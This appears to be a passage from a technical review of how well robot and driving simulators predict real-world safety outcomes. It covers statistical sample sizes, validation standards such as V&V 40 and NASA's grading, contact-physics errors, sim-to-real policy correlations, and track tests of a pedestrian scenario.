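In the earlier near-miss example, the estimates are 0.034 from 500 road scenarios and 0.0225 from 2,000 simulated ones. The variance of each is roughly θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n, which gives 0.0000657 for the road and 0.000011 for the simulator. The simulator's estimate minus the road estimate is −0.0115, with a standard error of 0.0088. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation gives the earlier probability of 0.83, which is below the required 0.95, so Zhao and colleagues refuse certification.

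About 86% of the variance comes from the 500 road scenarios, so more simulated runs help very little. If the simulated rate stayed at 2.25%, even an unlimited number of runs would raise the probability to only about 0.85.

Doubling the simulated runs also fails to secure certification, so the example moves on to an improved simulator, which just passes with 58 near misses in 2,000 runs. Zhao and colleagues then run it 50,000 times and obtain a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. This narrow interval applies only to the simulator's near-miss rate. The 500 road scenarios give a best estimate of 3.4%, which is outside that interval, and are compatible with rates from about 1.8% to 5.0%. Zhao and colleagues accept that using the simulated rate for the real vehicle would need separate evidence, for example about the quality of the physical models.

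The tolerance of 0.02 is a bigger problem, because it is 59% of the measured road rate. If the road tests had produced 5 near misses in 500 scenarios and the simulator could not produce any, the same calculation would give a probability of 0.99 that the rates agree to within 0.02, and the simulator would pass. A tolerance set as a fraction of the real rate would prevent this, and Zhao and colleagues note that relative error often matters more in real safety cases.

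When failures are rare, a small real sample will usually contain none, and a simulator that misses the same failures will appear to agree with it. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, there would be a 95% chance that 500 road scenarios would contain no failures. Passing the test therefore does not prove that the simulator is faithful, although failing it is good evidence that something is wrong with the simulator or the sample. The normal approximation also becomes inaccurate when failures are rare.

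### The rule of three

A run of tests without a failure still sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If each test independently fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 cleared plans cause harm, a builder needs about 30,000 paired tests of cleared plans with no false clearances. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. If one false clearance occurs, the builder needs about 47,000 tests. At one minute per test, 30,000 tests take about three weeks of continuous running. Showing a rate below one in a million would take 3 million tests, or nearly six years.

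The rule also applies to the 100 emptier glasses, none of which spilled. Their true spill rate could be as high as 3%, so the overall estimate of 0.2% could be far too low.

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) describes tests of a robot that hands objects to people. The robot's control code crashed in 1 of 500 simulated runs, but the researchers saw no such crash in 100 tests with real users. This difference is weak evidence that the simulator was wrong, because even if the real crash rate were also 0.2%, 100 tests would show no crash 82% of the time. The real tests only limit the rate to about 3%, which is 15 times the simulated rate. The researchers accept that the crash might never occur on the real robot, and suggest using the simulated rate as the more cautious assumption.

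The rule assumes that the tests are independent and represent the intended use. Carrying the same glass along the same path 30,000 times shows little about other glasses. Simulated runs cannot simply replace real ones, but statistical methods can combine the two when their results agree closely case by case.

Measuring a continuous quantity such as tilt requires far fewer tests than counting spills, because every test gives a value for the error. But estimating a risk of 1 in 10,000 from 50 measured errors requires assuming a shape for the tail of the error distribution, and 50 tests are too few to confirm that shape.

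### What engineering standards require

Engineering standards require more evidence when a wrong decision would have worse consequences. The main standard for medical devices is *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which engineers call V&V 40. Like NASA's standard, it considers both the consequence of a wrong decision and the model's influence on the decision. The combination is called model risk, and a higher model risk requires more rigorous evidence.

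The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follows the same approach in its guidance for manufacturers, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). The manufacturer states the question, the model's role in answering it and the model risk before planning the tests. In a webinar of the same title, Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist, gave an example with three grades for the number of real samples: one, several but too few for statistics, or a statistically relevant number. A medium model risk could justify the middle grade. The guidance does not set a required level for any type of submission.

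The evidence can be limited even when a decision depends heavily on the model. Park and Lee (2026), in *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, applied V&V 40 to metal plates that hold broken ribs together. They rated the model's influence as high for one use, where simulation alone would justify adding more screw holes, and medium for another, where it would support physical tests of new shapes. They applied the stricter requirements to both uses, but their plan still called for only one test condition and too few samples for statistics.

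The model agreed with the bending tests to within 5%, and it predicted that the extra holes would change performance by less than 0.2%. The predicted change is much smaller than the permitted error, so the conclusion holds only if the error is almost the same for both designs. Park and Lee did not physically test the plates with extra holes, and they acknowledge that such tests would provide complementary evidence.

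V&V 40 does not specify how large a difference between model and experiment is acceptable, as the FDA notes in its *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*. In *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques*, Hariharan, D'Souza and colleagues (2017) propose a way to decide this when there is a clear safety limit. They simulated a blood-like fluid flowing through a narrow nozzle to check whether the shear stress stayed below the level that destroys red blood cells. The model failed a direct statistical comparison with laboratory measurements at both flow rates. They then compared the model's error with the gap between the stress and the safety limit, allowing for the uncertainty in each. By that standard, the model was good enough at the lower flow rate, but not at the higher rate in places where the stress came close to the limit.

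NASA's standard grades validation from 0 to 4. Level 1 requires only that the model makes sense in theory for its intended use. Level 2 requires its key results to agree with measurements from a similar system. Level 3 requires agreement with the real system in a representative environment, and level 4 requires agreement for every output, in the real operating environment, at test points spanning the full operating range. At levels 2 to 4, a more detailed simulation that meets the same level can replace the measurements. Level 4 would be hard for most robot checks to reach, because homes and workplaces contain more situations than anyone can test.

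NASA lets each project set its own criterion for agreement, but requires at least some overlap between the uncertainty intervals of the simulated and real results. That minimum is too weak for a safety check. If the simulated tilt is 4° ± 1.5° and the real tilt is 6° ± 1°, the intervals overlap between 5° and 5.5°. Yet a check with a 5° limit and no margin would clear the plan, and the real tilt would probably exceed the limit. A less precise simulator also passes more easily, because wider intervals are more likely to overlap.

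Learned simulators fit these standards poorly. V&V 40 covers physics-based models, and the FDA's guidance excludes models that consist only of machine learning. NASA (2025) has added advice on AI models to the handbook that accompanies its standard.

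## Robot simulators: contact physics and the success of trained policies

A robot arm moving through empty air is comparatively easy to simulate. It is harder to simulate the gripper closing on a glass or the glass touching the table, because the simulator has to calculate when two bodies touch, whether they stick or slip, and how strongly they rebound. Most of the physical harm a robot can do also involves contact, so a safety check depends heavily on these calculations.

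### The rules of contact

Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, set out the laws that robot simulators try to follow. Solid bodies cannot pass through each other. Let v be the speed at which two touching surfaces move apart, and n the impulse (force multiplied by time) with which they push on each other during one time step. Then

n ≥ 0, v ≥ 0 and n·v = 0

Under the no-penetration rule that engineers call the Signorini condition, surfaces in contact can push but not pull, and they can separate but not sink into each other. The product of the contact force and the separation speed is zero because surfaces that are moving apart no longer push.

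Coulomb's law of friction limits the sideways impulse f:

|f| ≤ μn

where μ is the friction coefficient. If an impulse within this limit is enough to hold the surfaces together, they stick. Otherwise they slide, and friction opposes the sliding with its full strength, μn. For rebounds, the usual model is a coefficient of restitution, which is the speed after an impact divided by the speed before it. It is close to 0 for a lump of clay and would be 1 for a perfect bouncing ball.

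An error in the friction coefficient, μ, can leave a simulator's prediction unchanged or reverse it. Suppose a robot arm carries a glass on a flat tray. Friction can accelerate the glass by at most μ times gravity, which is 3.9 m/s² if the real μ is 0.4 and 4.9 m/s² if the simulator uses 0.5. If the arm accelerates the tray at 3 m/s², the glass stays put in both the simulation and reality. At 4.5 m/s², it stays put in the simulation but slides in reality. Contact errors therefore tend to be heavy-tailed, with many small errors and a few very large ones.

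Contact forces are hard to compute because they change abruptly. Two surfaces exert no force on each other until they touch, and then they exert whatever force stops them from overlapping. The forces also may not have a unique solution. A four-legged table can stand still with its weight split among its legs in many different ways, so the laws for rigid bodies do not determine the force on each leg.

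Popular simulators get around this by softening the rules or by accepting approximate solutions. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, describe three approaches. The simulator Drake lets bodies overlap slightly and pushes them apart as if a stiff, damped spring sat between them:

F = kδ(1 + bδ̇)

where δ is the depth of the overlap, δ̇ the speed at which it grows, k the stiffness and b the damping. With the stiffness that best suited a 0.37 kg cube, the cube would sink about a third of a millimetre into the table if one point carried all its weight. MuJoCo, which is popular with researchers who train policies, softens the whole contact problem so that it always has a single solution that a computer can find quickly. Bullet, originally a program for computer graphics, keeps the bodies rigid but adjusts one contact at a time. It stops after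 a fixed number of rounds, even if the forces are not yet consistent with each other.

Softened friction can make objects slip when they should stay still. If friction is proportional to sliding speed, an object at rest gets none, so a glass on a slightly tilted tray creeps downhill however good its grip. Acosta, Yang and Posa note that strong softening in MuJoCo can cause this kind of slip, and that objects can also glide past each other without touching. A two-second check may not be affected, but one that simulates holding a glass for a minute could be.

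### Tossed cubes and a landing biped

The same three researchers compared all three simulators with 550 recordings of a 10 cm acrylic cube tossed onto a wooden table. For each simulator, they searched for the friction, stiffness and damping that best reproduced the tosses. They started each simulation from the cube's measured position and speed and compared the simulated path with the recorded one. The table gives the average error along the path, with its standard deviation across tosses.

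| Simulator | Position error (% of cube width) | Rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5 ± 8.2 | 16.5° ± 20.0° |
| Bullet | 14.9 ± 8.9 | 16.5° ± 20.2° |
| MuJoCo | 25.1 ± 10.8 | 21.7° ± 21.4° |

A position error of 1.4 cm is good for a tumbling cube. But the researchers tuned and scored the simulators on the same tosses, so these figures show each simulator at its best, with one cube on one table.

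In Drake and Bullet, the spread of the rotation errors is larger than their average, and in MuJoCo it is almost as large, which suggests that the simulators predicted a few tosses very badly. In some of these, the simulated cube slid where the real one bounced, and the two came to rest on different faces. Someone building a safety check would want it to recognise such cases in advance and give no verdict. The researchers looked for a property that distinguished these tosses and found none, although many involved an edge or corner hitting the table.

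The real cube hardly bounced, with a coefficient of restitution of about 0.125. Drake and Bullet reproduced these nearly inelastic landings well but gave the cube too little rebound. MuJoCo gave it more rebound, but its softer impacts let the cube sink deeper into the table. The researchers conclude that the simulators capture inelastic impacts "surprisingly well" but generally fail to reproduce elastic ones. A dropped steel bolt bounces much more than this cube, so a simulated prediction of where the bolt comes to rest deserves less trust.

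A tilt test measured the real friction coefficient as 0.18, but the best-fitting values were 0.10 in Drake, 0.22 in MuJoCo and 0.36 in Bullet. The fitted value evidently compensates for other faults in each contact model, so a builder cannot assume that the fitted value will work for another object or that the measured value will work better. Smaller time steps did not improve the predictions, which suggests that the errors come from the structure of the models rather than from numerical approximation.

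The second test used 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. The researchers started the Drake and MuJoCo simulations just before landing, replayed the measured motor torques and compared the simulated and real motion over about the next 50 milliseconds. They left out Bullet because it could not represent an important effect of the robot's motors and gears. Both simulators closely matched how fast the body's downward motion slowed. They did worse when Cassie landed on the back of its feet, because the simulated body twisted too much. The simulated feet touched the ground only at points, so they lacked the contact area that helps a real foot resist twisting.

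The researchers kept the time window to fifty milliseconds so that errors in their model of the robot would not obscure errors in the simulated contact. That is long enough to study an impact but too short to find out whether the robot stays upright.

These results are from 2021, and all three programs have changed since. Newer measurements mostly concern how well a simulated arm follows commands. For *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), the company X Square Robot replayed recorded movements and tuned its simulated arms until they stayed within millimetres of the real ones. The tuning penalised both the average error and occasional large deviations, which an average can hide. But the company warns that the settings that best match a path may not be best for handling objects, where impacts and unmeasured forces also matter. Its own results, described below, support this.

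### Simulated tests of whole policies

Most recent comparisons of robot simulators with reality measure the success of trained policies. Many of these policies are vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Such a policy reacts to the images, so it can correct small physical errors. It can also fail because the simulated images look wrong, even if the physics is right.

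SIMPLER, a simulated benchmark that Li and colleagues published in 2024, pastes the simulated robot and objects onto a photo of the real background to make its images look more realistic. This works only with a fixed camera, and most recent policies also use a camera on the robot's wrist. Jain and colleagues solved this problem in POLARIS by rebuilding the whole scene in 3D from a few minutes of video. The reconstruction consists of many small coloured discs, which a computer can draw from any angle. A physics engine simulates the contacts, using standard values for contact physics and estimating most masses from a default density.

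The comparison covered five policies in six scenes, with 20 real and 50 simulated runs of each policy in each scene. The average correlation was 0.83, and the lowest in any scene was 0.81. Before the simulated runs, Jain and colleagues trained every policy further on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. Without this training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately. The real robot ran the original policies, so the simulated runs tested slightly different ones. This is acceptable for ranking, but a safety check should test the exact policy that will run.

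*MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) used more than 230,000 simulated indoor environments and no extra training. For picking up objects, simulated and real success had a correlation of 0.96. The real results came from 752 picking tasks in RoboArena, a benchmark in which several institutions test policies on the same type of robot. The simulated scenes were not copies of the real ones. For opening and closing drawers and doors, the correlations were positive but much less certain, because fewer real runs were available.

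*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (June 2026) compares three simulators and reports less favorable results. The researchers ran five policies on nine tabletop tasks, varying the appearance of the scene, the layout, the wording of the instruction and the objects. They made 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The average rank correlation between simulated and real results was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. REALM's correlation rose to 0.88 after the policies were given a little extra training in it.

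At the other extreme, *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 between simulated and real results on two tasks. The team scanned one real workspace and compared three policies in the simulated copy and in the workspace itself.

| Simulator | What the researchers compared | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 5 policies, matching tasks | 0.40 | 0.40 |
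| VLA-Arena | 5 policies, matching tasks | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| REALM | 5 policies, matching tasks | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| REALM, after extra training | 5 policies, matching tasks | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| POLARIS | 5 policies, copied scenes | 0.83 | not given |
| MolmoSpaces | policies on picking, different scenes | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| DREAM | 3 policies, one copied workspace | 0.98 and 0.99 | 1 on both tasks |

(DREAM's rank correlations follow from the fact that its simulator put all three policies in the right order on both tasks.)

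### Why the correlations differ

Part of the spread comes from the choice of measure. REALM's 0.70 becomes 0.79, close to 0.83, when measured in the same way as POLARIS. Rank correlation also moves in large steps with five policies, because swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation by 0.1. REALM's lead over VLA-Arena equals little more than one such swap for each of the four types of change. VLA-Arena's figure ranged from 0 when the scene's appearance changed to 1 when the wording changed.

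How much the policies differ from each other matters even more. Suppose the simulator's errors are unrelated to how good a policy is. If the real success rates have a standard deviation of σ and the simulator's errors a standard deviation of τ, then the expected correlation is roughly

r = σ / √(σ² + τ²)

If a simulator has errors of 10 percentage points, its predictions have a correlation of 0.95 with the policies' real success rates when those rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, but only 0.45 when the standard deviation is 5 points. The simulator is equally accurate in both cases. Sato and colleagues added an older type of policy to their comparison to cover a wider range of performance. This is a reasonable way to test whether the simulator can tell good policies from bad ones, but it makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

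Chance in the real tests also lowers the correlation. For each type of change, the June comparison ran each policy five times on each of nine real tasks, for a total of 45 runs. If two policies succeed about half the time on every task and truly differ by 5 percentage points, 45 runs each will rank them in the wrong order about a third of the time, which would make even a perfect simulator appear wrong.

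Averaging over many scenes, as researchers do with RoboArena results, can raise the correlation between simulated and real results because errors that differ from scene to scene partly cancel. POLARIS reports an average correlation of 0.83 within single scenes, but a correlation of 0.98 with RoboArena's overall scores (for four of the five policies). The single-scene figure is more relevant to a factory that wants to know how a policy will behave at one workstation.

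The simulators still differ, and appearance seems to account for many of the differences. Jain and colleagues tested visual and physical mismatch separately and found signs that visual mismatch caused more error. Extra training on simulated images therefore helps, but only up to a point. In REALM, ten demonstrations per task gave the best agreement with reality. With twenty, the simulator was worse than with none at showing which changes most reduce a policy's performance, probably because the policies had adapted too closely to the simulated tasks.

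For safety, it matters more that a simulator shows the right weaknesses than that it gets the ranking right. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects reduced success the most, followed by changes of layout. REALM reproduced this pattern, but in VLA-Arena changes of layout reduced success the most and unfamiliar objects had a much smaller effect. An operator who used VLA-Arena to plan safety tests would therefore test unfamiliar objects too little.

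### Errors that a high correlation can hide

In DREAM, simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in five of the six comparisons, and equal in the sixth. The correlation was almost perfect because the simulated rates were too low by similar amounts for nearly all the policies. In a check that blocks policies with low simulated success, this bias would cause false alarms rather than false clearances. The bias may be smaller than it looks, because each real rate comes from 15 runs and a gap of 7 to 14 points is about one or two runs. Even with no bias, all five differences would be in the same direction about 6% of the time.

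X Square Robot found much larger errors. *X2Real Technical Report* compares simulated and real results for one policy on eight tasks, so its correlation shows how well the simulator predicts which tasks are hard, not which policies are good. On five ordinary tasks, such as putting fruit in a basket, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.96. Adding three tasks that need precision lowered it to 0.74, or 0.84 when the company gave credit for partial progress.

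One of the three tasks was to put a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf. The policy succeeded in 70% of real runs and in none of the simulated ones. When the simulated robot failed to place the glasses properly, a small difference in contact between simulation and reality could make their legs fold. The policy had not been trained on folded glasses in this situation and could not recover.

X Square Robot considers the simulator adequate for evaluating real performance because the overall correlation is 0.84. It may be adequate for comparing tasks in general, but an operator who relied on it for the glasses task would reject a policy that works most of the time. This error is on the cautious side, but the correlation does not guarantee that future errors will be.

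Even similar success rates can hide different behaviour. In a task that involved putting a spoon in a bowl, the policy succeeded in 100% of real runs and 80% of simulated ones. The real robot picked up the spoon at the first attempt. In the simulated run that the company describes in detail, the robot needed about ten attempts, and nearly every other simulated run went the same way. The extra attempts hardly affect a success score, but they matter a great deal for safety because ten attempts give the robot ten times as many chances to knock something over. If the simulated robot had succeeded at the first attempt and the real one had needed ten, the simulator would have missed most of the risky contacts.

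A simulator can also rank policies well when its physics is inaccurate. Jain and colleagues varied the friction and mass of objects by up to 20% and the arm controller's settings by up to 10%. All the policies did worse, but the correlation stayed at 0.76 or above. They consider this a strength, and it is one for comparing policies. But for the glass on the tray, a 20% error in friction is enough to turn a correct verdict into a false clearance.

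The setup of a simulated test can also add errors. Kim and colleagues found that the gap between two policies' simulated success rates on picking depended on the wording of the instruction. The rates were within 1% of each other with phrases that were common in the policies' training data, but 14% apart with other phrases. X Square Robot also let GPT-6-Astra, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, control the simulated robot. The model succeeded in 36% of runs, slightly more than the company's own specialised policy. But it took over 30 seconds to choose each group of movements, and the simulator paused while it did so. A real glass rolling towards the edge of a table would keep moving during that time, so this success rate is little evidence of how safe the model would be around moving objects.

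### Learned video simulators

Some researchers replace the physics engine with a neural network trained on videos of robots. The network predicts the next camera images from the previous ones and the robot's action. The policy chooses its next action from the predicted images, and the process repeats. Researchers don't have to model the objects or measure their friction, but the predicted objects may not obey the laws of contact.

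In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) report the closest match to real rankings for a simulator of this kind. They ran eight policies in the learned simulator, starting each 30-second run from the opening images of a real RoboArena run. An AI model, GPT-4o, scored each of the resulting 4,186 videos from 0 to 5. The average scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real RoboArena scores, and a rank correlation of 0.970. The evaluation took about 100 hours on a single high-end chip.

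The main difficulty is that errors grow over time. A video simulator normally learns from real images, but when it runs it has to continue from its own slightly faulty ones. Jeon and colleagues therefore trained theirs partly on its own output, mixing in real images so that the simulated robot would keep following its commands. Earlier methods that relied entirely on self-generated images made plausible videos in which the robot's movements no longer matched its commands. That would be dangerous in a safety check, because the video would look convincing but show a different plan from the one being checked.

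Their scoring method also shows that such a simulator is far from being a safety check. Objects in the videos sometimes vanish. To avoid blaming the policy, the researchers told GPT-4o to look for such faults in the wrist-camera images and to give credit for progress made before them. This is fair for comparing policies, but if a glass vanishes halfway across the table, a safety check has no information about the rest of its path. The check should treat the run as inconclusive and block the plan.

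Jain and colleagues had much less success with Ctrl-World, an earlier video simulator. Its videos often showed made-up events when the robot touched objects, and it clearly misranked the five policies. The two results are not directly comparable because the policies, scenes and scoring all differed. RoboWorld's score is an average over about 520 videos per policy, and the correlation rose with the number of videos. The ranking could therefore be correct even if many individual videos were wrong.

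In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's robotics team adapted the video model Veo to follow a robot's actions and compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy. The simulator predicted which versions would do better. The team also used edited scenes to search for simulated runs in which a policy broke safety rules. Jain and colleagues call such results promising but note that the scenes were narrower than their own.

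An imperfect simulator is useful for finding failures, because people can examine each unsafe run and, where possible, repeat it on a real robot with soft or worthless objects. A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence, because the comparison with real trials measured how well the policies performed their tasks, and a simulator can predict task performance accurately while missing rare accidents.

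### Damage that success scores do not count

Almost all the figures above measure whether the robot completed its task. In POLARIS, a policy earns points for reaching, lifting and placing the object. In DREAM, a run succeeds if the final scene is right. A robot that knocks over a vase on the way to the object can get full marks under either rule. In MolmoSpaces, a robot that puts an object into a container fails if it moves the container more than 10 cm, so it can still succeed after shoving a full bowl 9 cm across the table.

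DREAM cannot simulate some accidents because it computes physics only for the robot, the movable objects and a flat supporting surface. Everything else in the workspace is only an image, so the simulated arm can pass through a shelf or a lamp. The researchers accept this because they mainly use the simulator to produce training data. They discard demonstrations in which the robot disturbs other objects, bumps its target before grasping it or moves its joints too fast. A builder could use similar rules in a safety check, but would first have to add solid versions of the surroundings.

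Breakage is harder to include because simulated rigid bodies do not crack. The builder has to decide separately how much force a glass or a finger can take and compare that limit with the simulated forces, which are less reliable than the simulated motion. When a 0.37 kg cube hits a table at 1 m/s and stops, the total impulse is 0.37 newton-seconds. The average force is 370 newtons if the cube stops in 1 millisecond, but 37 newtons if it takes 10 milliseconds. The cube ends up at rest in both cases, but a fragile object might survive only the smaller force.

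Acosta, Yang and Posa found this kind of error in MuJoCo, where contacts lasted longer and had lower peak forces than in the other simulators. A damage rule based on peak force would then pass some damaging impacts as safe, even if the simulated cube landed in the right place. Similarly, if several combinations of forces on the four-legged table produce the same motion, a simulator can get the motion right and still put the load on the wrong leg.

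Impact speed is a safer basis for a damage rule, since the simulators reproduced the landing speeds of Cassie's main joints well. The builder can set the limit by dropping or striking a few real objects at known speeds and noting when they break. A gripper can crush a glass at almost no speed, so the check also needs a limit on grip force that the real hand enforces. Limits for people have to come from existing injury data, and the simulator has to include a person. Video simulators do not compute forces, so they can show damage only if it is visible and the network has learned what it looks like.

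## Driving simulators compared with test tracks and roads

A driving simulator has to predict not only physics but also what the car's cameras and laser scanners would detect, and how the driving software and other road users would react. But researchers have directly compared driving simulators' "safe" or "unsafe" results with what a real vehicle did, while few such tests exist for robot manipulation.

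### A hesitating pedestrian, simulated and real

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, made an early comparison of this kind with a full-size car. They built a detailed virtual copy (a digital twin) of part of a test site in Concord, California. In it, a car running the open-source driving software Apollo turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed in front of it at 1 m/s, stopped partway and then walked on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before stopping and how long the pause lasted.

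A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the centre of the pedestrian. The car's centre is 2.1 m from its front bumper and 0.95 m from its sides, so the limit extends only 0.4 m beyond the bumper but 1.55 m beyond each side.

The researchers simulated 1,294 cases, of which 2% were unsafe. They chose seven to repeat at the real site: two unsafe cases (F1 and F2), three safe cases that were close to unsafe ones (M1 to M3), and two safe cases whose neighbours were also safe (S1 and S2). A real car running Apollo made 23 runs of these cases, with a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half a day for about 25 runs.

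| Case | Simulated minimum distance (m) | Real minimum distances (m) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 |

Counting each real run against the simulator's verdict gives this table:

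| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated as unsafe | 5 | 3 |
| Simulated as safe | 1 | 14 |

The simulator was right about five of the eight runs it marked as unsafe (62.5%, with an exact 95% interval of about 24 to 92%). In one of those five, the car hit the dummy. The simulator's false clearance rate was 1 in 15 (6.7%, with an interval of about 0.2 to 32%). Both intervals treat the runs as independent, but many runs repeat the same case, so the real uncertainty is larger.

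The researchers also picked the cases by hand, which makes the detection rate hard to estimate. The simulator had marked five of the six unsafe track runs as unsafe, a detection rate of 83% for those runs. If the track results held for all 1,294 cases, so that 62.5% of those marked unsafe and 6.7% of those marked safe were really unsafe, the detection rate would be only 16%, because the simulator marked 98% of the cases as safe. This estimate is probably too low, since 10 of the 15 runs marked safe came from the three cases chosen for being close to unsafe ones. The other five runs had no violations, but five runs are too few to show how safe such cases are.

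Cases F1, F2 and M3 each had both safe and unsafe runs on the track. A single verdict of safe or unsafe for each case would have been wrong for some runs, so a useful check would have to estimate the probability of harm.

*COLA* (2023), a paper on computing delays in automated vehicles, cites the track results as evidence that its own simulations would carry over to the road, though it used a different simulator, CARLA. It reports that 62% of the behaviours simulated as unsafe led to "real crashes", but only one of the eight runs ended in a collision.

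### The errors in metres

Across the 23 runs, the real minimum distance was on average 1.5 m greater than the simulated one, with a standard deviation of 2.8 m. The simulator therefore erred on the safe side on average, but the scatter was large enough that the real car could still come closer than predicted. In one run of M3, the simulator predicted a distance of 5.85 m and the real car came within 1.94 m of the dummy. That error is only about two standard deviations from the mean, so ordinary scatter could explain it without an unusual failure of the simulator.

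Small distances are dangerous in this scenario, so the margin formula uses the simulated distance minus the real one, which makes the bias −1.5 m. For a risk of one in a thousand in a case that only just passes, the margin is −1.5 + 3.09 × 2.8, or about 7 m. The check could then pass only cases with a simulated distance of at least 9.5 m, which rules out all seven. Leaving out the extreme run at 14.38 m lowers the threshold to about 8 m, which still rules them all out. At a tolerated risk of one in 20, the threshold falls to 5.5 m, and the check would pass S2 and M3, the case with the near miss.

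A better simulator might not reduce the scatter much, because repeated real runs of the same case had a standard deviation of about 2.6 m. Some of this variation came from the test equipment, since a person started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended and errors in satellite positioning could shift the car's starting point. Those errors would not matter on a real road, but the driving software could also behave differently in identical situations, and a safety check has to allow for that.

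### Why the simulator could not support guarantees

To separate the simulator's errors from those of the equipment, Fremont and colleagues measured how the dummy had really moved in four runs and simulated each run again with that movement. They then compared the car's real and simulated trajectories using the Skorokhod distance, which allows for differences in both position and timing. If x(t) is the real position at time t and y(t) the simulated one, the distance is the smallest value of

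max( maxₜ |r(t) − t|, maxₜ ‖x(t) − y(r(t))‖ )

over all functions r that speed up or slow down the simulated clock without reversing it. The first term is the largest shift in time, in seconds, and the second is the largest remaining gap in position, in metres. Two trajectories that match except for a gap of 1 m at a single point have a distance of 1, and so do two that match except for a delay of 1 second.

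The measure suits safety checks because it describes the worst case. If a builder could prove that the real trajectory always stays within a known distance of the simulated one, a simulated run with a safety margin larger than that distance would guarantee a safe real run.

The average distance between reality and simulation ranged from 5.1 to 10.9 across the four runs. None of the seven simulated cases cleared the limit by more than 3.5 m, so a bound as large as those average distances could not guarantee that any of them was safe. The researchers concluded that the simulator was realistic enough to produce similar-looking runs but not accurate enough for guarantees about the real car.

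A second measure, the gap averaged over the whole trajectory, was only 0.9 to 1.4 m, so the simulated car followed the real one fairly closely most of the time. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly.

Even repeated simulations of the same run differed, by 1.1 to 3.7 on the Skorokhod measure. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator. A builder can easily measure this variation by running each simulation several times, and can withhold clearance when the results conflict.

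### Later comparisons

Researchers have published many comparisons since 2020, but few report how often simulated and real tests give the same verdict. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies that measure the gap between simulation and reality or try to reduce it. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only 8 reported a pass/fail or disengagement rate, while 107 compared sensor data or how well the software recognised objects. Those comparisons are indirect evidence, because a more realistic image may not change what the car does, while a small timing error can decide whether it stops in time. The review calls for shared sets of paired tests that report both false passes and false failures and separate routine cases from borderline ones.

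*Mind the Gap!* (2021) has the numbers for such a table, though for a one-sixteenth-scale car. One of three neural networks steered the car using camera images, and the car had to stay on an 11 m track. The researchers distorted the images with blur, noise, artificial fog and other effects, and repeated each test in a virtual copy of the track. They scored each run by whether the car left the track, whether it recovered and how early it failed.

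| Disturbance | Same score | Worse in reality | Worse in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, noise, fog and similar (285 cases) | 165 | 76 | 44 |
| Adversarial patterns (36 cases) | 20 | 0 | 16 |

(An adversarial pattern is a small change to an image, computed to make a network steer wrongly.)

The simulator predicted better outcomes than occurred under ordinary disturbances and worse outcomes than occurred under adversarial ones. A single correction for bias would therefore make one group of predictions worse. The researchers suggest that noise in real images weakens the adversarial patterns.

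In 86 cases where the simulated car completed the track without a failure, the real car failed 25 times, a false clearance rate of 29% (95% interval about 20 to 40%). In 21 of the 25, it left the track and did not recover. The researchers could reduce this rate by using the network's uncertainty, which they estimated during the simulated runs. Among the 44 cases with the lowest uncertainty, the real car failed in 4, or 9%. A builder could clear only such cases and run real tests on the rest, although 9% is still far too high for a full-size car.

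The simulated and real cars used networks of the same design, but the researchers trained one set on virtual images and the other on real ones. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the networks rather than the simulator. In undisturbed driving, the distributions of steering commands in simulation and reality were statistically indistinguishable, but the distributions of the car's position on the track differed, so comparing steering alone would have overstated the simulator's accuracy.

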